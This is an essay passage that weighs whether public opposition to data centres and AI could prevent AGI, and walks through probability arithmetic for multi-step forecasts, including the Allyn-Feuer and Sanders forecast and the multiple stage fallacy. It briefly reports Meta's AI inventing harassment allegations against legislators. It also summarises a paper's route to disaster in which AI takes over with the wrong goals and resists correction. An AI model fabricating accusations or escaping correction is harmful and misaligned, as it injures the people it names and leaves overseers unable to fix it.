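In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill for a national moratorium on data centres. Another bill, which would make data centres pay for their own grid upgrades, has much wider support, and a House committee approved it by 52 votes to 0 in July. Its supporters evidently expect more data centres to be built, since the bill deals with who should pay for the upgrades they need.

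### Why people object

Nearly all the reasons officials give are practical. The council in Denton, Texas, cited utility costs, the environment and grid reliability when it approved a 90-day pause, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Hochul mentioned bills, water and noise. Both sides cite jobs. Critics say a finished data centre employs few people, while the plumbers' and pipefitters' union complained that New York's pause "kills good-paying union jobs".

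Official reasons aren't a perfect guide to motives, however. Courts can overturn a local board's decision on a project if it rests on unsupported complaints or personal opinion, so a councillor who opposes a project because they dislike AI has good reason to cite water use instead.

The exit poll that CBS News describes gives a better idea of what voters think. Most believed AI does more harm than good, and those voters opposed having a data centre in their community. Voters who thought AI will help society were more open to one. So the opposition isn't only about noise and water, but the poll doesn't show that voters dislike artificial minds as such. Someone who expects AI to take her job, or who gets nothing from it, has less reason to put up with noise and a higher bill. The New Brunswick activist was complaining about companies when he aimed his insults at "Big Tech".

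Outside money may well have helped to organise protests, but it can't easily explain why voters in so many places sided with the protesters in secret ballots. Some in the industry dismiss the opposition as the work of outsiders. Commentators have accused national environmental groups of funding supposedly spontaneous campaigns, and one developer claimed that his opponents had arrived by bus.

Restrictions on AI products are a more direct test of whether people object to artificial minds, and there are fewer of them. In November Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots inside, after people saw unsettling videos of them. The ban is about as close as current law comes to restricting AI for being uncanny, but Hochul's stated aim was to protect children, and adults can still talk to the same chatbots. The same month, she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users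 about mistakes. Its sponsors had introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against them and other legislators.

Safety incidents caused most of the company pauses, and none of the companies said it had stopped because artificial minds shouldn't exist. A pollster could separate the motives behind the local votes by asking opponents whether they would accept a quiet data centre that supplied its own power, used hardly any water and cut their bills. If most refused but would accept a warehouse on the same terms, their objection would be to AI or to the companies that make it.

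### Delay and prevention

A simple calculation shows how much opposition it would take to turn delay into prevention. Goldman's forecast implies that the electricity use of American data centres will grow by about 46% a year, since 31 × 1.46² ≈ 66. Suppose that opponents hold capacity a fraction *s* below what it would otherwise have been, and keep it there, while growth continues at the same rate. Developers then reach any given level late by

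delay in years = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(1.46).

If opponents keep capacity a quarter below its original path, the delay is about nine months, rising to about 22 months if they keep it at half. These are delays in building data centres. AGI itself might be delayed by more or less, because better methods can make up for missing hardware. But the figures show why a very large number of projects can be cancelled with only a fairly short delay.

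A defender of the refusal argument can fairly challenge the calculation's assumption that growth continues. Opposition might reduce the growth rate itself, as it seems to have done with nuclear power. American banks now check whether a project has local support before they lend, according to Dagens PS, and developers have to spend heavily before they know whether they will get permission. If lenders lost confidence in most places where a large data centre could go, growth might slow for decades.

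Opposition has not yet stopped AGI development. In 2026, AI spending rose, the Texas permit pause ended after eight weeks, and the New York moratorium has an expiry date. Preventing AGI would require permanent limits on training itself, applied to every company and country capable of building it. No government has adopted even temporary limits of this kind.

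## Combining the steps into a probability

After judging each step of an argument about AGI, a reader still has to work out what those judgements imply together. The arithmetic is short but easy to misuse. The probabilities in the worked examples are illustrations for readers to replace with their own.

### Evidence that hardly changes the estimate

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AGI will never be built, and then you consider a new piece of evidence. You update by converting the probability to odds and multiplying by the evidence's likelihood ratio:

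new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 30% means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If people are equally likely to tell frightening stories about artificial beings whether or not anyone ever builds AGI, the stories have a likelihood ratio of 1, and your estimate stays at 30%. If the ratio is 1.2, the odds rise to 0.51 and your estimate to about 34%. Even 1.2 is probably too high. It was reasonable for stories as evidence of an inborn aversion, but it takes several more steps to get from that aversion to the claim that nobody will ever build AGI.

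Counting the stories separately could make them look much more important. Ten stories with a ratio of 1.2 each would multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and raise your estimate from 30% to 73%. This would be right only if the stories were independent, but many of them borrow from each other. You would also be counting the stories twice if you had them in mind when you chose 30%.

Some possible evidence would matter much more. For example, the United States and China might sign a treaty against building AGI and let inspectors into each other's data centres. If this were five times as probable in a world that never builds AGI as in one that does, seeing it happen would raise your estimate from 30% to 68%.

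### The probability of refusal

The refusal argument depends on several steps all happening, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. Each step's probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

| Step | Illustrative probability | Result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is possible | 0.9 | 4% |
| Strong opposition lasts | 0.7 | 5% |
| It binds every capable developer | 0.15 | 25% |
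| The restraint holds to 2100 | 0.4 | 9% |

The product is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.4, or about 4%. The last column shows how much each step lowers the result. Becoming certain that opposition will last raises the result only to 5%, so a defender gains little from another poll showing that people dislike AI. The chance that the opposition binds every developer deserves the most scrutiny, because raising it from 0.15 to 0.5 raises the result to about 13%.

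A defender can argue that 0.15 is too low because it reflects today's politics. The figure should describe a world where strong opposition has already lasted, perhaps for decades and in every country that could build AGI. Governments in that world would be more willing to agree on a ban than today's are. This is a good objection, and anyone who based 0.15 on President Trump's refusal to slow AI down should reconsider it. But the restraint also has to begin before AGI is built, which is a reason for a lower figure.

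The table leaves out the claim that humans are *by nature* averse to artificial minds. Adding that claim as a fifth step with a probability of 0.3 would lower the result to about 1%, but this would be a mistake, because people could oppose AGI for other reasons, such as losing their jobs. An inborn aversion is one possible cause of lasting opposition, so it belongs in your reasons for choosing 0.7.

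### How long restraint lasts

The chance that restraint holds to 2100 is hard to guess directly, so it may be easier to estimate the chance that it holds for a single year.

Suppose five developers could build AGI, and each has a 99% chance of abstaining in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the probability that all of them abstain for *t* years is 0.99⁵ᵗ. For thirty years, it is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use the same arithmetic for disasters in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They point out that if five kinds of disaster each happen about once a century, the chance of at least one in twenty years is roughly 63%.

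If one shared ban covers all five developers and has a 99% chance of surviving each year, the probability that it lasts thirty years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If the developers instead act independently and each has a 99.9% chance of abstaining each year, the probability that all five abstain for thirty years is higher, at about 86%.

| Arrangement | Yearly reliability | Chance of lasting 30 years |
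|---|---|---|
| Five independent developers | 99% each | 22% |
| One shared ban | 99% for the ban | 74% |
| Five independent developers | 99.9% each | 86% |

The comparison makes the shared ban look slightly better than it is. The ban's 99% has to cover every way it could fail, including a member cheating in secret, and that reliability is harder to achieve as more developers join. The number of capable developers may also grow. If AGI became cheap enough for twenty independent groups to build, and each had a 99.9% chance of abstaining each year, the chance that all of them would abstain for thirty years would be 55%.

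You can also use the model to check the 0.4 in the refusal calculation. For a ban that began in 2040 to have a 40% chance of lasting until 2100, it would have to be about 98.5% reliable each year. If it depended on five independent developers, each would have to be about 99.7% reliable each year. If those figures seem too high for any government you can think of, that is a reason to lower the 0.4.

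If a ban on AGI has the same risk of failing every year, it will almost certainly fail eventually, however small that risk is. A ban that is 99.9% reliable each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. For a ban to have a real chance of lasting forever, its yearly risk of failure has to fall over time. If the risk started at 1% and halved every twenty years, the ban would have roughly a 75% chance of lasting forever. The risk might fall like this if refusing to build AGI became as ingrained as the taboo against cannibalism. But it could also rise, for example if better methods made AGI easier to build in secret.

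### A forecast with ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the best-known forecast of this kind for an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. At the time, Sanders worked at OpenAI and Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK. They estimated the chance of *transformative* AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a human costs, with the limit set at $25 an hour. They gave each of ten steps a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded, and later repeated the exercise for 2100.

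| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, good robots exist | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
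| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions don't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The method that produces the 0.4% also gives transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, so the low figure doesn't show that AGI is a fantasy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they expect AGI eventually and that the low figure comes mostly from the tight deadline. A war that stops chip production for five years could easily make AGI miss a twenty-year deadline, while a deadline nearly eighty years away leaves time to recover.

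Their figures for regulation are also relevant to the refusal argument. They think people and governments have a 30% chance of stopping transformative AGI from arriving by 2043, but only a 10% chance of stopping it from arriving by 2100. They call the 30% a guess. Whatever the exact numbers, a lower chance for 2100 is reasonable, because delaying AGI for a long time is much easier than preventing it forever.

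The answer also depends heavily on the definition of AGI. A machine that did all of a chemist's or lawyer's intellectual work for $500 an hour would be an AGI in the ordinary sense, but it wouldn't meet the paper's definition. If you drop the steps about running costs, robots, and mass production of chips and power, the remaining probabilities for 2043 multiply to about 9%, more than twenty times the original answer. This is only a rough correction, since the other figures might have been different for an easier target. The figures also date from 2023, before the sharp rises in AI systems' scores on unfamiliar games and hard mathematics.

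### When the steps are linked

Critics objected to the forecast's method as well as to individual figures. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1 likely*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader doubted that this kind of method would have done well on historical examples. He also called the case "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required too many separate successes. He compared it to estimating whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. The chance is about 50%, but requiring each quantity to be above average gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%, because that ignores the cases where a high number makes up for a low one. Very efficient algorithms could similarly make up for expensive chips.

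The reader later conceded that the paper allows for efficient algorithms in its estimate of running costs, but he still wondered what some of the other figures meant. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities throughout. For example, they assigned chip production a much higher probability than they would have if AGI weren't already on its way.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also suggest that if you think some steps are so closely linked that they succeed or fail together, you can keep the probability of the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing this with their five technical steps for 2043 leaves only the 16% for running costs and raises the overall figure from 0.4% to about 6%. The steps surely aren't linked that tightly, but the change shows how much the overall figure depends on a judgement about how closely they are linked, which readers can't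 see from the figure alone.

Links between steps matter just as much for the refusal argument. Suppose the United States and China each have a 30% chance of banning AGI. A critic who multiplies these figures gets a 9% chance that both do, but this assumes that the two decisions are independent. The chance could be close to 30% if each country would ban AGI only because the other had agreed to, or close to zero if either would treat the other's ban as an opportunity to get ahead.

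### Nate Silver's six stages

When people estimate the probability of a later step, they find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have succeeded. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, explains that Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's estimates for the remaining two implied a chance of at most 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

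Silver's error was assuming that a candidate who had won the first four stages would still have no better than a 50% chance at the fifth. Those wins were evidence that the candidate was more popular than Silver had thought. The article doesn't claim that 2% was a foolish forecast in August.

A ban on AGI could surprise people in the same way. Suppose a new ban is equally likely to be strong, with a 99.9% chance of holding each year, or weak, with a 95% chance, and you can't tell which. The ban has about a 59% chance of lasting thirty years. If it does last, it is now 82% likely to be the strong kind, and its chance of lasting another thirty years is about 83%. Someone who kept using the original 59% would be making Silver's mistake, this time by underestimating the refusal argument.

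The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the article quotes, thinks people should give up this style of forecasting and calls it "a doomed methodology". One of his reasons is that people are reluctant to give probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. For example, a critic could replace "the restraint binds every capable developer" with eight requirements, such as an American law, a Chinese law, a treaty, inspections and controls on chips. If each has a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all eight comes out at about 6%. But two governments that had signed the treaty would probably also pass the laws, so most of the later figures should be far above 70%.

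Jeff Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him, and Yudkowsky had criticised the estimate. Kaufman agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps succeeding and that people tend towards middling probabilities. He also admits that his first attempt had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. But he points out that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will get through each stage of a sale, and says this works much better for them than guessing the final number.

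Kaufman's defence is persuasive for sales, where a business can count last month's customers at each stage, but nobody has a record of previous worldwide bans on AGI. People who refuse to multiply still need an estimate, though, and theirs may be too high. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) discusses a claim that people often fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. A defender who gave each of the four refusal steps a 70% chance might think the whole argument was probably right, when the product is only 24%.

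Before he built his model, Kaufman decided how high a probability would persuade him to sign up for cryonics. This is a good habit, and someone who cares about AGI policy could copy it by deciding in advance what chance of refusal would change their plans. It also helps to estimate the probability of the whole conclusion directly before multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If the two results are far apart, at least one needs correcting, and it may be the multiplied one.

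### Adding the other routes

The 4% is the chance that refusal prevents AGI until 2100. AGI might also fail to arrive because it is impossible or too difficult, and the probabilities of these routes have to be added. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for the risk of disaster from advanced AI. The first route requires that the AI arrives, takes over and has the wrong goals. The paper then adds a second route, in which the AI's goals are right at first but people can't correct it later. If every step had a 50% chance, the first route would have a probability of 12.5% and the second 6.25%, so leaving out the second would miss a third of the total.

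The 0.9 in the refusal calculation leaves a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. Suppose also that if AGI is possible and refusal doesn't prevent it, there is a 10% chance that nobody manages to build it by 2100. That adds about 9 percentage points to the chance that AGI isn't built by then.

To get from "not by 2100" to "never", we need to know how many of these failures would be permanent. All the failures due to impossibility would be. Suppose half of the bans still in force in 2100 would last forever, and a quarter of the technical failures would never be overcome.

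| Reason AGI isn't built | Not by 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|
| It is impossible | 10% | 10% |
| People refuse it | 4% | 2% |
| It is too difficult | 9% | 2% |
| Total, from unrounded figures | 22% | 14% |

Most of the chance of "never" in this example comes from the 10% assigned to impossibility. A reader who finds the impossibility proofs unconvincing might lower that to 1%. The chance of no AGI by 2100 then falls to about 15%, and the chance of "never" to about 5%. Refusal now makes up a large share of the remaining chance of "never", though it is still unlikely.

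Confusing "not yet" with "never" causes larger errors when a forecast covers a shorter period. For instance, the expert panel's forecast implies about a 60% chance of no AGI by 2050 but at most a 20% chance that AGI never comes. A sceptic who treated the 60% as the chance of "never" would at least triple the panel's figure.

Adding routes can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how someone can make an outcome look likely by listing many ways it could happen, which is the opposite of Silver's mistake. If a sceptic gives ten reasons why AGI may never be built, and each seems to have a 10% chance of being decisive, the chance that at least one is decisive is 65% if they are independent. But "the models will run out of data" and "the models can't learn from so few examples" are nearly the same reason, since a machine that learned from fewer examples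 would need less data. The three routes in the table avoid this problem because they can't overlap. AGI counts as refused only if it is possible, and as too difficult only if nobody has successfully banned it.
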